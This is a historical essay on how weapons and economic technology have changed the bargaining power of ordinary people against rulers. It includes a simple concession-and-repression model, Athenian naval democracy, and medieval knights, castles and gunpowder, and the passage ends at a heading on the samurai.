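# How military and economic technologies have moved political power, from the war galley to AI

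## How a technology can give people power or take it away

Every ruler, whether a king, a party or an elected government, needs soldiers to fight, workers to produce and taxpayers to pay for both. Military service, work and taxes are sources of power, meaning things a ruler needs, so the people who supply them can make demands. Those people have leverage when they can win concessions by threatening to withhold what they supply, to disobey or to revolt. The idea that technology shifts this leverage goes back at least to Aristotle, who tied forms of government to ways of fighting. Writers on artificial intelligence have revived it, because a machine that could do most human work might leave rulers needing hardly anyone.

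If a town's walls take 5,000 men to defend and its prince cannot afford to hire that many, he has to keep the townsmen willing to fight. He holds taxes down and lets the guilds judge their own disputes. If a gunmaker then sells him cannon that let 300 paid soldiers hold the same walls, he has little need of the townsmen. They are as numerous and as brave as before, but they have less to bargain with in the next quarrel over taxes. An invention can also give people more power. If the best available defence took 10,000 men, the prince would have to win over the surrounding villages as well.

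The same cannon also changed the prince's position towards his neighbours. Power between states and power within a state can move in different directions. The town is now safer from foreign armies, but its people are weaker against their own ruler. Much writing on military history conflates the two, and a claim that some weapon "shifted the balance of power" is hard to assess without knowing which balance it refers to.

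### Service, taxes, revolt and competition

Technology affects political power most directly through military service. Rulers bargain with the people who fight for them, and weapons affect how many fighters they need. In the standard account of Western Europe, which Hariri and Wingender summarise in *The Perils of Modern Arms*, muskets took little training and worked best in volleys, so success in battle required large armies. These armies required recruits, money and officials to manage both, and rulers gave representation in return for taxes and conscription. But the sociologist Yagil Levy points out that groups differ in their ability to turn military service into rewards in civilian life, above all rights, so a minority without allies could fight for years and gain no new rights.

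Production and tax form a second link, which can outlast the first. A state that needs few soldiers may still need millions of people to work and pay taxes. It may also have to satisfy its creditors, even if it has plenty of recruits. In the European case, rulers also granted legal rights to holders of government debt, who did not have to serve as soldiers. Technology affects this link by changing the kind of work an economy needs and the cost of war. Hariri and Wingender argue that twentieth-century arms eased the fiscal pressure on governments because these weapons destroyed more for each unit of money spent.

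Revolt depends on what weapons ordinary people can get and what they would face if they used them. Some economists represent a government's repressive capacity by the number of soldiers it needs to put down an uprising. Hariri and Wingender (2025) observe in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* that this makes repression a kind of labour productivity. Better guns let fewer soldiers put down the same uprising, just as better looms let fewer weavers make the same amount of cloth.

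These three links concern a ruler and the ruled. Competition between states explains why an arrangement that works in one country spreads to others, even where both the people and their rulers would have preferred to go without it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, proposed this mechanism in a 2015 article on technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change more than people's choices do. An older reply to that view held that technology merely opens a door, to which Dafoe's answer, repeated in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A group may ignore an invention until another group gains an advantage from it, but must then adopt it or risk losing resources to that group.

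Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa regime, which lasted roughly 200 to 250 years, samurai stood at the top of society, and the government gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. He says the country forgot the technology, though his argument requires only that Japan fell far behind. In 1853 Commodore Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the government that emerged set out to learn everything it could from Western industry. Japan had been free to choose for as long as stronger states left it alone. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that the sea had given Japan time that a country on the Asian steppe would not have had.

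Hariri and Wingender recorded when states adopted 29 kinds of weapon between 1816 and 2023, and measured how long each state lagged behind the first adopter. States that fought a war within ten years of a weapon's invention adopted it about 4.7 years sooner than others, and states whose neighbour had already adopted it did so about 7 years sooner. Accounting for wealth, material strength, democracy and lasting differences between countries reduces these gaps to about 2.5 and 3.2 years. This is a correlation, and a government planning a war may buy the weapons first. But in *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad reach a similar conclusion about new technology in general, that countries adopt it to avoid attack or coercion by others.

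Competition can favor either rulers or the people, because it spreads whichever kind of army wins wars. That may be a small professional force or a large conscript army, and conscription can bring bargaining with it. The strength of competition also varies. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although the fear of falling behind a rival can still push governments into reform.

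### Andreski's ratio and Orwell's rule

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski defined the military participation ratio as the share of a population that serves in its armed forces. A country of 20 million people with a million soldiers has a ratio of 5 per cent. Andreski expected societies with a high ratio to be less unequal, because more of their members shared in what he called "naked power", the ability to use violence.

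Andreski thought the effect of mass military service depended on how tightly soldiers were controlled as well as how many served. According to *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), a summary of his book on the history blog Liberty and Power, he expected armies that combined broad mobilisation with strict subordination to produce larger, more centralised states and sharper social ranks. He also thought the growing superiority of organised forces over unarmed civilians made it fairly easy to hold a population down. A million conscripts under tight command may therefore have less influence than a hundred thousand militiamen who keep their weapons at home.

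The ratio has remained in use partly because it is easy to calculate. Our World in Data's *Military personnel as a share of total population* (2026) gives it by country for 1816 to 2022. Margulies (2024), who studies conscription, argues that laws on compulsory service vary too much in purpose and enforcement to support general claims, and that researchers have overlooked the military's size relative to society. The ratio is best read as a sign of how many people could make demands, since it counts people and not their bargaining strength.

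In *You and the Atom Bomb*, a newspaper essay of October 1945, George Orwell argued that despotism tends to prevail when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that common people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He put tanks, battleships and bombers in the first group, and longbows, muskets, rifles and hand grenades in the second. A simple weapon, he wrote, "gives claws to the weak", as long as nobody can counter it. His best example was the musket, which was fairly effective and simple enough to make almost anywhere, and which helped the American and French revolutions to succeed. Orwell acknowledged that the rule had exceptions, and went on to make a forecast about nuclear weapons.

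The rule covers power both within states and between them, because his examples include citizens who rose against their own government and peoples, such as the Boers and Moroccans, who used rifles against foreign powers. "Expensive" can also mean two things. It can refer to the price of a single weapon. A tank costs far more than a musket, which keeps it out of rebels' hands. It can also refer to the price of the force a weapon delivers, which has fallen. Hariri and Wingender note that modern weapons do more damage both per soldier and per unit of money. This frees the state from needing a large army. A weapon could have a high unit price without delivering force more cheaply, or the reverse.

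### A small model of concession and repression

A ruler who faces a demand can concede, repress or ignore it. Suppose the ruler loses C by conceding and R by repressing. If the ruler ignores the demand, people will revolt or refuse to cooperate with probability p, and the ruler will lose D if they do, so the expected loss is p × D. The ruler concedes when C is smaller than both R and p × D.

Suppose the ruler's yearly revenue is 100. The people want lower rents and seats on the council, which would cost the ruler 30. Repressing them would cost 40 in soldiers' pay and lost output. Doing nothing would carry a 50 per cent chance of a revolt or general strike that would cost 90, an expected loss of 45. Conceding costs the least, so the ruler lowers rents and grants the seats.

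A new weapon lets half as many soldiers control the same streets, so repression now costs the ruler 20. Conceding still costs 30 and ignoring the demand still costs 45, so the ruler represses. The people are as angry and organised as before, and they work just as hard.

A ruler will concede at most the smaller of R and p × D, so that figure roughly measures the people's leverage. In the example it falls from 40 to 20. The table adds two more cases with invented numbers. In one, machines take over most of the work, so the ruler would lose 20 instead of 90 from a revolt or strike. In the other, people acquire cheap rifles, which double the original cost of repression and raise the chance of revolt to 70 per cent.

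| Case | Cost of repression | Expected loss from ignoring the demand | Most the ruler would concede | Response to a demand costing 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 45 | 40 | Concede |
| A weapon halves the cost of repression | 20 | 45 | 20 | Repress |
| Machines replace most workers | 40 | 10 | 10 | Ignore |
| People acquire cheap rifles | 80 | 63 | 63 | Concede |

When machines replace workers, a ruler can ignore the workers' demands without shooting anyone. An observer who looked only for violence would miss this loss of power.

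The arithmetic leaves out whether people trust the ruler to keep a concession. A ruler who lowers rents this year can raise them again once the crowd has gone home. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote to prevent unrest and revolution, and use this problem to explain why those elites did not just hand out money. Elites could stop paying later, but a wider franchise changes who makes that decision. In another paper, Acemoglu and Robinson add that small concessions may look weak and invite larger demands, which can leave an elite to choose between repression and full democracy. In the second row of the table, a ruler willing to give up 20 might settle with people who would accept 15, but if only full democracy would keep the peace, easier repression removes the bargain entirely. The formal theory is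 less settled than the intuition. Acemoglu and Robinson corrected the first proposition of their original model, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) is a comment on that correction.

Concessions also differ in kind. In *Polyarchy*, his 1971 book on how governments come to permit open opposition, Robert Dahl distinguishes the freedom to contest a government from the share of people who may take part. Britain had vigorous political competition by the end of the eighteenth century but very few voters, while the Soviet Union had universal suffrage but almost no legal opposition. A wide franchise alone is therefore weak evidence that ordinary people hold power.

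Repression is one of the costs in the model. A ruler needs people to carry it out, and soldiers may refuse to fire on their neighbours. If the ruler needs fewer people, there are fewer who can refuse.

### Five questions for comparing cases

The mechanisms and the model together suggest five things to ask about any technology, from the oared warship onwards.

1. How many people must cooperate for the ruler to use it? This includes those who build, supply and repair it as well as those who fight with it.
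2. Can those people refuse together? Ten thousand men in one dockyard can organise more easily than ten thousand scattered farmers.
3. Who can afford it? A weapon that a village can buy has different effects from one that only a treasury can.
4. Can the ruler use it at home? Hariri and Wingender, who first collected their data to study internal repression, left out ballistic missiles because governments rarely use them internally.
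5. Does the state still need broad taxes? If it does, people who have lost their importance as soldiers keep some leverage as earners.

The answers need not agree. A navy may depend on thousands of skilled sailors and be nearly useless against a rebellion inland.

### Why causes are hard to prove

There are few cases to learn from. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) traces how railways enlarged armies and precise long-range weapons later made large ones less desirable. It covers only thirteen great powers over four centuries, and because those powers fought and copied one another, they are not independent cases. Hariri and Wingender's data cover far more states, but they show only whether a state had a weapon, not how many, and they omit warships.

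Weapons and wealth also tended to change together. In Western Europe the leading arms makers were industrialists. Krupp and Vickers made steel, and Henry Bessemer developed his steel process to build more durable artillery. The same industrial growth created middle classes that demanded political rights, so better guns and wider voting could appear together without either causing the other. Elsewhere modern arms often arrived long before modern industry. Hariri and Wingender call this mismatch a coercive imbalance, and researchers use it to help separate the effect of arms on democracy from the effect of industrial growth. The separation is imperfect because rulers choose when to import weapons, and a ruler who already fears an uprising has an extra reason to buy them.

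Politics can also shape which weapons a society uses. Tokugawa Japan's government favoured the samurai order and suppressed guns, so the lack of guns was a result of samurai dominance rather than its cause. In a democracy, a government that must answer to soldiers' families has good reason to buy weapons that put fewer soldiers at risk, so labour-saving weapons may be a result of popular power as well as a threat to it.

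Dafoe observes that scholars who study decisions in detail tend to see people making choices, while those who compare centuries tend to see technology setting the direction. Both can be right at their own scale, but the long view makes it easy to treat a weapon as the cause of a political change just because it came first. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can make this mistake without noticing. A persuasive case should also show that rulers came to need different people, that people used the position they gained or suffered from losing the one they had, and that comparable places without the technology took a different course.

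## Rowers and democracy in ancient Athens

The Athenians found a rich vein of silver at Laurion and in 483 BC began to spend it on a fleet of about 200 warships. Three years later that fleet did much to defeat a Persian invasion at Salamis. Over the following decades Athens became the leading naval power in Greece, and its poorer citizens gained a larger part in its juries and public offices. Greek writers of the time, several of them hostile to democracy, thought the fleet was a major reason for this political change.

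### Manning 200 ships

The warship was the trireme, a wooden galley about 37 metres long with a bronze ram at the bow. Its rowers sat in three tiers, one man to an oar, and tried to drive the ram into the side of an enemy ship. A full crew was 200 men, about 170 of them rowers. The rest were marines, archers and specialists such as the helmsman and the boatswain. The city supplied the hull, and a rich citizen called a trierarch recruited the crew and paid much of the expense.

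A fleet of 200 ships therefore needed 34,000 rowers, and 40,000 men in all. Only adult men counted as full citizens. In *Studies in the Population of Aigina, Athens and Eretria*, Hansen (2006) gives two rival estimates of their number in the fourth century, about 21,000 and about 31,000, and prefers the higher. On his age tables, nearly three quarters of them were between 20 and 49, and perhaps nine in ten of those could serve in an emergency. The higher estimate gives about 20,500 men, enough to row 120 ships, and the lower gives 13,900, enough for 82. Athens had more citizens at its peak in 431, but it also had 13,000 heavy infantrymen in the field army that year, so citizens alone could hardly have rowed the whole fleet.

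The shortage made poor men valuable. A heavy infantryman, or hoplite, bought his own shield and armour, and a cavalryman kept his own horse, but a rower needed neither. In war the city now depended on rowers from the thetes, the lowest of the four property classes, and could not replace them in a week, because rowing in time with 169 other men takes practice.

### Aristotle and the Old Oligarch

In *Politics*, Aristotle expected a strong oligarchy, or rule by a few, where the land suits horses, because only the owners of large estates can keep them. He thought heavy infantry favoured a somewhat broader oligarchy, since hoplites, the soldiers who served in it, were usually well off. He called light infantry and naval forces "an entirely democratic element". He explained Greek history in the same way, writing that cavalrymen governed after the kings because infantry was useless until it learned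 to fight in formation. As cities grew and hoplites became stronger, he wrote, more people gained a share in government.

Aristotle had several mechanisms in mind. One is prestige. The "naval multitude" won the battle of Salamis and so strengthened the democracy, just as the nobles of Argos tried to put down the people after gaining a reputation in battle at Mantinea. Another is dependence, which is leverage in the strict sense. Oligarchs who distrust their own people in wartime can hire mercenaries, whose commander may make himself tyrant, or they can share power with the people they have to use. The last is fighting at home. Lightly armed men can outmanoeuvre cavalry and hoplites in a civil conflict, so an oligarchy that recruits them from the poor, he warned, "raises a power against itself". Prestige and dependence apply to rowers, but the third mechanism does not, because triremes are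 of little use in street fighting.

A blunter version appears in the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a short tract that survives among the works of Xenophon. Modern scholars call its unknown author the Old Oligarch. He dislikes democracy and refers to the poor as the worst people, yet he thinks it right that they have more than the rich and well-born, because they are the ones "who man the ships and impart strength to the city". He lists steersmen, boatswains, lookouts and shipwrights, and ranks their contribution far above the hoplites'. He concludes that anyone should be able to hold office and speak his mind. He adds that the poor sensibly leave the generalships to influential men and keep the salaried posts for themselves.

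Historians often quote the Old Oligarch because a hostile witness has little reason to flatter rowers. But Osborne points out in *The Old Oligarch* that we know nothing about him beyond his text. Most recent scholars date the text to the 420s, though a few think it is a literary fiction from the next century, and it may be a spoof. It is good evidence that Greeks knew his argument about rowers, but weaker evidence that the argument was right.

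The tract also describes how the fleet affected people outside Athens. Subject cities on the mainland could join forces, but islanders could not, because the Athenians controlled the sea between them. Any city that needed to import or export had to stay on good terms with Athens. Allies had to bring their lawsuits to Athenian courts and flatter Athenian jurors. The fleet that gave poor Athenians more power at home also weakened whole cities abroad, although the Athenians usually backed the common people against the rich in those cities too.

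### The coup of 411

In 413 Athens lost a large fleet and army in Sicily. Two years later a group called the Four Hundred took control of the city, after persuading the people that the Persian king would pay for the war against Sparta. Most of the remaining fleet was at Samos, an island off the coast of Asia Minor, so thousands of men who might have voted against the change were away.

On Samos a local oligarchic party, the Three Hundred, attacked the island's democrats. Athenian crews defended the democrats, led by the men of the state ship Paralus, whom Thucydides describes in his *History* as all free Athenians and long-standing enemies of oligarchy. He writes that two leaders, Thrasybulus and Thrasyllus, then had the soldiers, especially those with oligarchic sympathies, swear to accept democracy, carry on the war and treat the Four Hundred as enemies. The forces held their own assembly,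 deposed the generals and captains they suspected and elected others. According to Thucydides, they told one another that the city had revolted from them, that the city's side was smaller and poorer, and that they "had the whole fleet" with which to make other cities pay.

The crews' leverage was clearest here, because they were together in one place and could raise money without the government at home, which could not protect its imports or its empire without them. They kept a democratic government alive overseas, and their hostility left the Four Hundred vulnerable, but people in Athens overthrew the oligarchy. Grote's nineteenth-century *History of Greece, Volume 8* traces its fall to a rising inside the city and then to a naval defeat near Eretria, after which the island of Euboea revolted. The oligarchy had lasted about four months. Power passed to a nominal body of Five Thousand, and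 soon afterwards to the whole citizenry.

### Defeat in 404 and 322

In 405 the Spartan commander Lysander captured almost the entire Athenian fleet at Aegospotami, on the grain route from the Black Sea. Athens held out under siege until its food ran low, then surrendered in 404. Sparta let it keep twelve ships and made it pull down its walls. Under pressure from Lysander, the assembly handed power to thirty men, who restricted full rights to 3,000 citizens and brought in a Spartan garrison.

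This sequence fits the thesis, since the poor lost their rights soon after the city lost its ships. The events of the following year fit it less well. Thrasybulus returned from exile with a small force and seized the port, Piraeus, whose inhabitants Aristotle considered more democratic than those of the city. Javelin and stone throwers supported his hoplites from a hillside there, which is consistent with Aristotle's remarks on light infantry. A Spartan king then chose to broker a settlement, and in 403 the Athenians restored the democracy, though they had hardly any navy. If poor citizens had held power only because the city needed rowers, democracy should not have returned before the ships did.

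Athens later rebuilt its fleet, and after Alexander the Great died, the city led a Greek revolt against Macedonia. In 322 BC the Macedonians beat the Athenians at sea and then on land. Antipater, who governed Macedonia, put a garrison in the port and limited political rights to men with property worth at least 2,000 drachmas. Plutarch writes in *Phocion* that more than 12,000 men lost the franchise because they were poor. Some stayed in Athens and felt the disgrace, while others moved to land that Antipater gave them in Thrace. Diodorus, a historian of the first century BC, says that 9,000 kept their rights. The manuscripts of his work give 22,000 for those who lost them, which many editors correct to 12,000. These figures imply a total of either 31,000 or 21,000 citizens, and modern historians are divided between the same two estimates. The property requirement excluded most citizens in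 either case, 71 per cent of the higher total or 57 per cent of the lower.

Foreign victors explain most of both changes. Wealthy Athenians who disliked democracy failed to hold the city without foreign troops in 411, and held it for longer when they had them. After 322 the constitution changed again in 318, 317 and 307, each time because a different Macedonian leader had become dominant. The Old Oligarch had already observed that, because Athens was not an island, rebels against the democracy could hope to bring in an enemy by land.

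The fleet still mattered, mainly because it protected Athens from other states. Philip II of Macedonia had beaten Athens on land in 338 but let it keep its navy and its democracy. He may have done so because a city that could import food by sea was hard to starve, or because he wanted its ships for a war with Persia. In 404 and 322 the Athenians first lost power against other states, and the poor lost their rights at home as a consequence. It is difficult to find a separate effect of the poor becoming less useful as rowers.

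### Did the fleet cause the democracy?

Athens had begun to turn democratic well before it had a great fleet. Cleisthenes reorganised the citizen body in about 508 BC, some 25 years before the silver that paid for the ships, and Aristotle says he enrolled many foreigners and slaves as citizens. Democracy may even have helped create the fleet. The Athenians could have shared out the silver among themselves, but their assembly decided to build ships instead. Poor men who could already vote had less reason than a closed oligarchy to fear a navy that would depend on them.

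Aristotle claimed only that the rowers strengthened an existing democracy. Earlier law had barred thetes, the poorest class of citizens, from office. Around 461 Ephialtes stripped the Areopagus, a council of former high officials, of most of its powers. Pay for jurors followed in the 440s, which let poor men afford to serve. By the fourth century, Hansen notes, thetes were acting as treasurers of Athena, although the law still reserved that post for the richest class. These changes all came after the victory at Salamis, some of them long after. According to the *Athenian Constitution*, which may be by one of Aristotle's pupils, the Areopagus was the first to gain from the victory, because it gave every crewman eight drachmas and got the ships manned when the generals had despaired. For nearly twenty years, the Areopagus drew more authority from the battle than the rowers did.

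Other naval states took a different course. Aegina, an island near Athens, sent out 70 ships in about 490, yet when its common people fought the rich around that time, they lost and 700 of them died. Aristotle cited Heraclea, a Black Sea city of moderate size with a large fleet, to argue that sailors need not be citizens, because a mass of villagers and farm workers could row while marines drawn from the infantry kept control of the ship. Defenders of the thesis can answer that Athens had far more ships and drew more of its crews from its own citizens. Hansen's reconstruction of Aegina's fleet in 480 includes only 2,500 citizens among its 9,000 men, along with 3,000 slaves and 3,000 hired foreigners. This answer is reasonable, but it concedes that rowers' ability to make demands depended on who they were, and not only on each trireme's need for 170 of them.

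Athenian crews were also mixed. A surviving inscription lists some ships on which more than half the rowers were slaves, and trierarchs hired foreigners freely. Several modern historians therefore regard the link between navy and democracy as largely an ideological illusion. The classicist David Rosenbloom replies that citizens dominated the ships even where they were a minority. They commanded, served as marines and supplied most of the specialists on deck, and they probably held much of the top tier of oars, with foreigners and slaves below. He also points to 411, when crews took political action at some risk. His best example, the Paralus, is unrepresentative because its crew had no slaves.

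A more radical view is that hired rowers helped democracy by letting citizens stay at home. Athenians had to attend in person to vote or sit on a jury, so a man at sea could do neither. Jury pay gave poor citizens a reason to stay and let others row. On this view, the fleet supported democracy through money. By one ancient count, tribute from the allies and taxes maintained more than 20,000 people. This would also explain why democracy continued after citizens no longer did much of the rowing, but not why it survived the loss of the empire.

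Athens also fits Andreski's theory poorly. According to Stokes-Avery's summary in *Sacrifice, Citizenship, and Democratic Power*, the theory holds that mass service makes a society more equal when soldiers own their equipment and more hierarchical when the state pays and equips them. Athenian rowers earned wages and owned none of their equipment, yet they belonged to one of the most equal citizen bodies in Greece. Max Weber, whom Stokes-Avery also discusses, thought that naval service gave the Athenian poor a political voice.

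Foreigners and slaves did get something for their work. The Old Oligarch complains that nobody in Athens may strike a slave or a resident foreigner, and explains that the city needs their money, trades and service in the fleet. In 406, desperate for crews, the Athenians freed slaves who had rowed at Arginusae and made them citizens. After the defeat of 338, the politician Hypereides proposed freeing every slave and giving citizenship to every resident foreigner, and an opponent prosecuted him for it. Citizen rowers could press their claims by voting in the assembly, but foreigners and slaves had to wait until the assembly was frightened enough to make them citizens.

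## Knights, castles and cannon: how nobles lost their armies

From about 1050 to 1300, armoured horsemen decided most large battles in western Europe. Kings had little regular tax income and few soldiers of their own, so they granted estates to fighting men in return for mounted service. Historians call such an estate a fief and the arrangement of fiefs and personal oaths feudalism, though many now doubt that it was ever a single system. Great landholders supplied much of a king's army, so he risked losing those soldiers if he quarrelled with them. By the late seventeenth century few nobles could still fight their king, and a common explanation is gunpowder.

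### What knights and castles were worth

Rogers (1993), in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War*, puts the cost of a knight's horses, armour and weapons at about £32 in the mid-thirteenth century, more than a foot archer earned in ten years. A crossbowman of the early fifteenth century could equip himself for about a fortieth of that sum. Knights also needed years of practice, which only men who lived off other people's work had time for. Infantry shielded the knights while they formed up to charge, but seldom won a battle without them.

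Castles let nobles refuse the king. A small garrison with enough food could hold one for weeks or months, while the king had to feed and pay a much larger army outside. Pierre Dubois, an early fourteenth-century French writer, complained that a king could hardly take a castle within a year, and that commanders therefore accepted "agreements which are unfavorable to the stronger party". Rogers thinks Dubois exaggerated, since many castles fell sooner to treachery or mining, but accepts his main point. In 1215 England's barons used their leverage to make King John agree to Magna Carta, which limited his power to tax them without consent and authorised twenty-five barons to seize his castles if he broke his word.

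### The stirrup debate

In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White Jr. traced this order to the stirrup. By his account, stirrups braced a rider so that he could strike with the weight of his horse behind the lance. Charles Martel, who ruled the Franks in what are now France and western Germany, grasped this in the 730s and wanted far more horsemen. Warhorses need pasture, so he gave his soldiers land in return for mounted service, and his successors spread the practice across much of Europe.

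The dates do not fit White's case. Hemming's *The Great Stirrup Controversy* recounts how D. A. Bullough and Bernard Bachrach used early texts to refute it in two articles in 1970. Later specialists added that stirrups do not appear in Western pictures until at least a century after they had supposedly transformed the Frankish army. When Martel beat a Muslim army near Tours in 732, his men fought on foot. The Anglo-Saxons knew of stirrups but fought on foot at Hastings in 1066. In the Bayeux Tapestry, made about 1080, Norman riders still throw their lances or stab overhand.

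Stirrups also mattered less to a rider than White supposed. Peter Connolly, an expert on the Roman army, rebuilt a four-horned Roman cavalry saddle, and the historian and horsewoman Ann Hyland tried it on her own horse. The saddle held a rider firmly enough to use a heavy lance without stirrups. In 2016 Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell measured lance blows and found that stirrups added less than 30 per cent to their force, while fifteenth-century saddles and lance rests doubled the energy that reached the target.

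Comparison with other peoples also counts against White. Sloan points out in *The Stirrup Controversy* (1994) that armoured cavalry fought effectively without stirrups outside France long before 700, and that after 700 other armies had both stirrups and armoured cavalry but no feudalism. He adds that the cause and effect could be reversed, because a leader who already relied on a few strong retainers would give them the best weapons for individual combat. The military historian Stephen Morillo similarly argued that good infantry need drill, which takes a strong central government to organise, whereas landed families train their own sons to ride. Weak government would then explain both the knights and their bargaining power. White himself had written that an invention "merely opens a door", and Dafoe's remark about competition was meant to answer that idea.

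### Archers and pikemen

Knights lost their dominance on the battlefield before cannon could break castles. At Courtrai in 1302, Flemish townsmen with pole-arms caught French cavalry on swampy ground and killed about a thousand knights. At Crécy in 1346, English archers and dismounted men-at-arms (knights and other heavily armoured soldiers) defeated a French army about three times as large.

Rogers argues that common soldiers gained politically as a result. The Flemish guilds that had raised the town militias won their own legal systems and control of their finances. In England, the Commons are first recorded meeting apart from the Lords in 1341, after a decade of victories by archers. Men with an income of 40 shillings a year from land had to own a bow, and the same income later qualified them to vote. In 1381 English rebels, many with longbows, rose against a poll tax and got rid of it.

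Rogers concedes that the Commons owed its influence as much to the king's need for taxes as to his need for archers. Curry, in *Guns and Goddams*, says English armies had so many archers because kings were short of men-at-arms and an archer cost sixpence a day, against a shilling for a man-at-arms. But Charles VI of France gave up a plan to train all his subjects with the bow when he realised that the archers together would be stronger than the princes and nobles.

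### How guns changed a siege

Early cannon did little to help kings take castles. When the English besieged Berwick in 1333, they fired stones at the town's houses and churches but still had to starve the defenders. Rouen held out against Henry V of England for almost six months in 1418 and 1419, until its food ran out.

Guns improved quickly between about 1400 and 1430. Gunsmiths lengthened the barrels of large guns from little more than the width of the ball to at least three times that width, so the exploding powder pushed the ball for longer and made it hit much harder. Gunners began to use powder in grains, which burned faster, and cheaper iron helped cut the price of cannon by about a third. Harfleur resisted an English army for about three months in 1440 but surrendered to the French in 1449 after 17 days of bombardment. Paying the same army for 17 days instead of 90 would save about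 four-fifths of its wages, though guns and powder were expensive.

Cannon also changed a defender's choices. Behind walls that could last six months, he could wait for a relieving army, for winter or for the king's money to run out. Once guns could open a breach in days, waiting gained him little, and he had to win in the field or come to terms. He could usually expect to leave alive if he surrendered early, but might be killed if the besiegers had to storm the breach. Townspeople who would have to pay for new walls also had a reason to open the gates. A king could therefore take many places with one set of guns, often without firing them.

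This is largely what happened when Charles VII of France recovered Normandy from the English in 1449 and 1450. An English document lists a hundred strongholds the French took, and Rogers notes that most surrendered without a siege. William E. Welsh's popular account credits the royal artillery with a crucial role in about 60 sieges, but Curry, who worked through the English army's financial records, found few places where bombardment decided the outcome. At Rouen the townspeople forced the English to surrender, and Mantes surrendered to save the walls its citizens had paid for.

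Curry also points to causes that had little to do with guns. During a truce, the English had cut their garrisons to 2,500 men at most. They had also lost their ally Burgundy, and their reinforcements came late. The English had used heavy guns for decades, but guns broke, powder ran short, and moving cannon to the siege of Le Mans in 1425 had taken 80 oxen. Thirty years earlier, many towns had surrendered to Henry V when he had only prepared to bombard them, and with weaker guns. Better artillery made the threat of bombardment more credible in 1449, but garrisons that expected rescue might still have held on.

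The defeat of the German knight Franz von Sickingen is a closer example of what guns did to a ruler's own nobles than Normandy, which was a contest between two kings. In 1523 Sickingen was at war with three princes and expected his castle at Landstuhl to hold for months. The princes' guns wrecked it in about a week and fatally wounded him.

### Angled fortresses and the price of war

In the early sixteenth century, Italian engineers developed fortifications to withstand siege guns. They built low, thick ramparts behind wide ditches instead of high stone walls, and used earth to absorb cannonballs. Angled platforms called bastions projected from the corners. Guns on each bastion could fire across the ground in front of the next, so attackers could not shelter at the foot of the wall. Historians call the design the *trace italienne*.

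A besieger now had to surround the fortress and keep his army there for months. Ayton and Price observe in *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective* that wars became series of long sieges, which could go on for years without a clear result. Defence was also expensive. Siena spent so much on new fortifications in the 1550s that it had too little left for an army, and it lost its independence in 1555. A rich province could build such fortresses to resist its king, as Dutch towns did in their revolt against Spain, but few noble families could afford them. In 1626 the French crown ordered the demolition of fortifications away from the frontiers, including older castles.

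### The Military Revolution

In a 1955 lecture, the historian Michael Roberts argued that a "military revolution" between 1560 and 1660 helped create the modern state. Dutch and Swedish commanders drilled musketeers to fight in lines, which required trained, permanent troops. Armies grew, and governments needed more taxes and officials to support them. Geoffrey Parker moved the start back to the early sixteenth century and argued that fortresses were the main cause of army growth, because states needed larger armies to besiege and garrison them. In a 1988 book, he also used the military revolution to explain how Europeans came to rule over a third of the world by 1800. This argument concerns power between states and depends on armed ships as well as armies.

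Historians have since proposed other dates for the revolution. Jeremy Black places it between 1660 and 1710, when armies grew fastest, while Rogers sees a series of separate revolutions that began in the fourteenth century. Curry remarks that scholars tend to date the revolution to the period they know best.

The disagreement over whether military change strengthened states matters more for political power. Black argues that stronger states made larger armies possible, not the reverse. David Parrott found no significant growth in French armies while the new fortresses were spreading. I. A. A. Thompson argued that Spain's growing army helped to ruin its economy and weakened the central government against regional revolts. Rogers describes a loop in which guns let a king take territory, which he taxes to buy more guns. He cites an estimate that real tax revenue per head doubled for western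 Europe's central governments between 1450 and 1500.

Curry thinks a state needs money and central control before it can field such artillery, and the French dates support her. By about 1440 Charles VII was collecting a regular tax and had outlawed private armies, almost ten years before his guns helped him retake Normandy. Rogers's loop may well have operated afterwards, but it does not explain how Charles paid for the first guns.

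### Where the nobles' power went

In 1439 Charles VII of France forbade nobles to raise troops or levy their own taxes without his permission. Some rebelled the next year and lost. In 1445 he set up permanent cavalry companies, paid by the crown and commanded by nobles. The nobles kept their rank, their estates and their exemption from the main tax, but they now led the king's soldiers instead of their own.

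The cost of war also led states to collect taxes more regularly and monarchs to employ university-trained administrators, according to Reed's *A Brief History Of Engineering*. French peasants paid more and gained no new rights in return, partly because exempt nobles had little reason to resist the tax. In Germany, which had no strong central crown, the princes who defeated men like Sickingen gained most.

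### Why guns had brought no democracy by 1500

Siege guns needed few people. Athens had needed tens of thousands of rowers, but the master of the English artillery crossed to France in 1430 with a train of 89 men. Many gunners were also foreigners, such as the Germans Henry V took to France in 1415. These specialists earned far more than ordinary soldiers, but they had no reason to demand rights for the local population. Siege guns also fit Orwell's rule about expensive weapons. In 1442 the French government spent more than twice as much on artillery as on bows, arrows, lances and other traditional equipment, and few rebels could match that spending.

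Handguns were much cheaper than cannon. Curry notes that they also took far less training than the longbow, which made each soldier easier to replace. Rulers also hired many of their troops through private contractors. The political scientist Burak Kadercan argues that this use of contractors limited the bargaining power of European armies, whereas the Ottoman Empire's standing army was strong enough to block reforms it disliked.

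Larger armies did not necessarily give common soldiers political power. In the early eighteenth century Sweden had about 100,000 soldiers and a population of little more than a million. If all of the soldiers had been Swedes, its military participation ratio would have been about 9 per cent, yet its king ruled as an absolute monarch. Andreski expected this kind of rule where a large army was under strict control. The Flemish guilds and the English Commons had done better because they could bargain as organised bodies. In the German Peasants' War of 1525 the rebels had guns but no common command, and the princes' armies killed tens of thousands of them.

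### The end of the samurai

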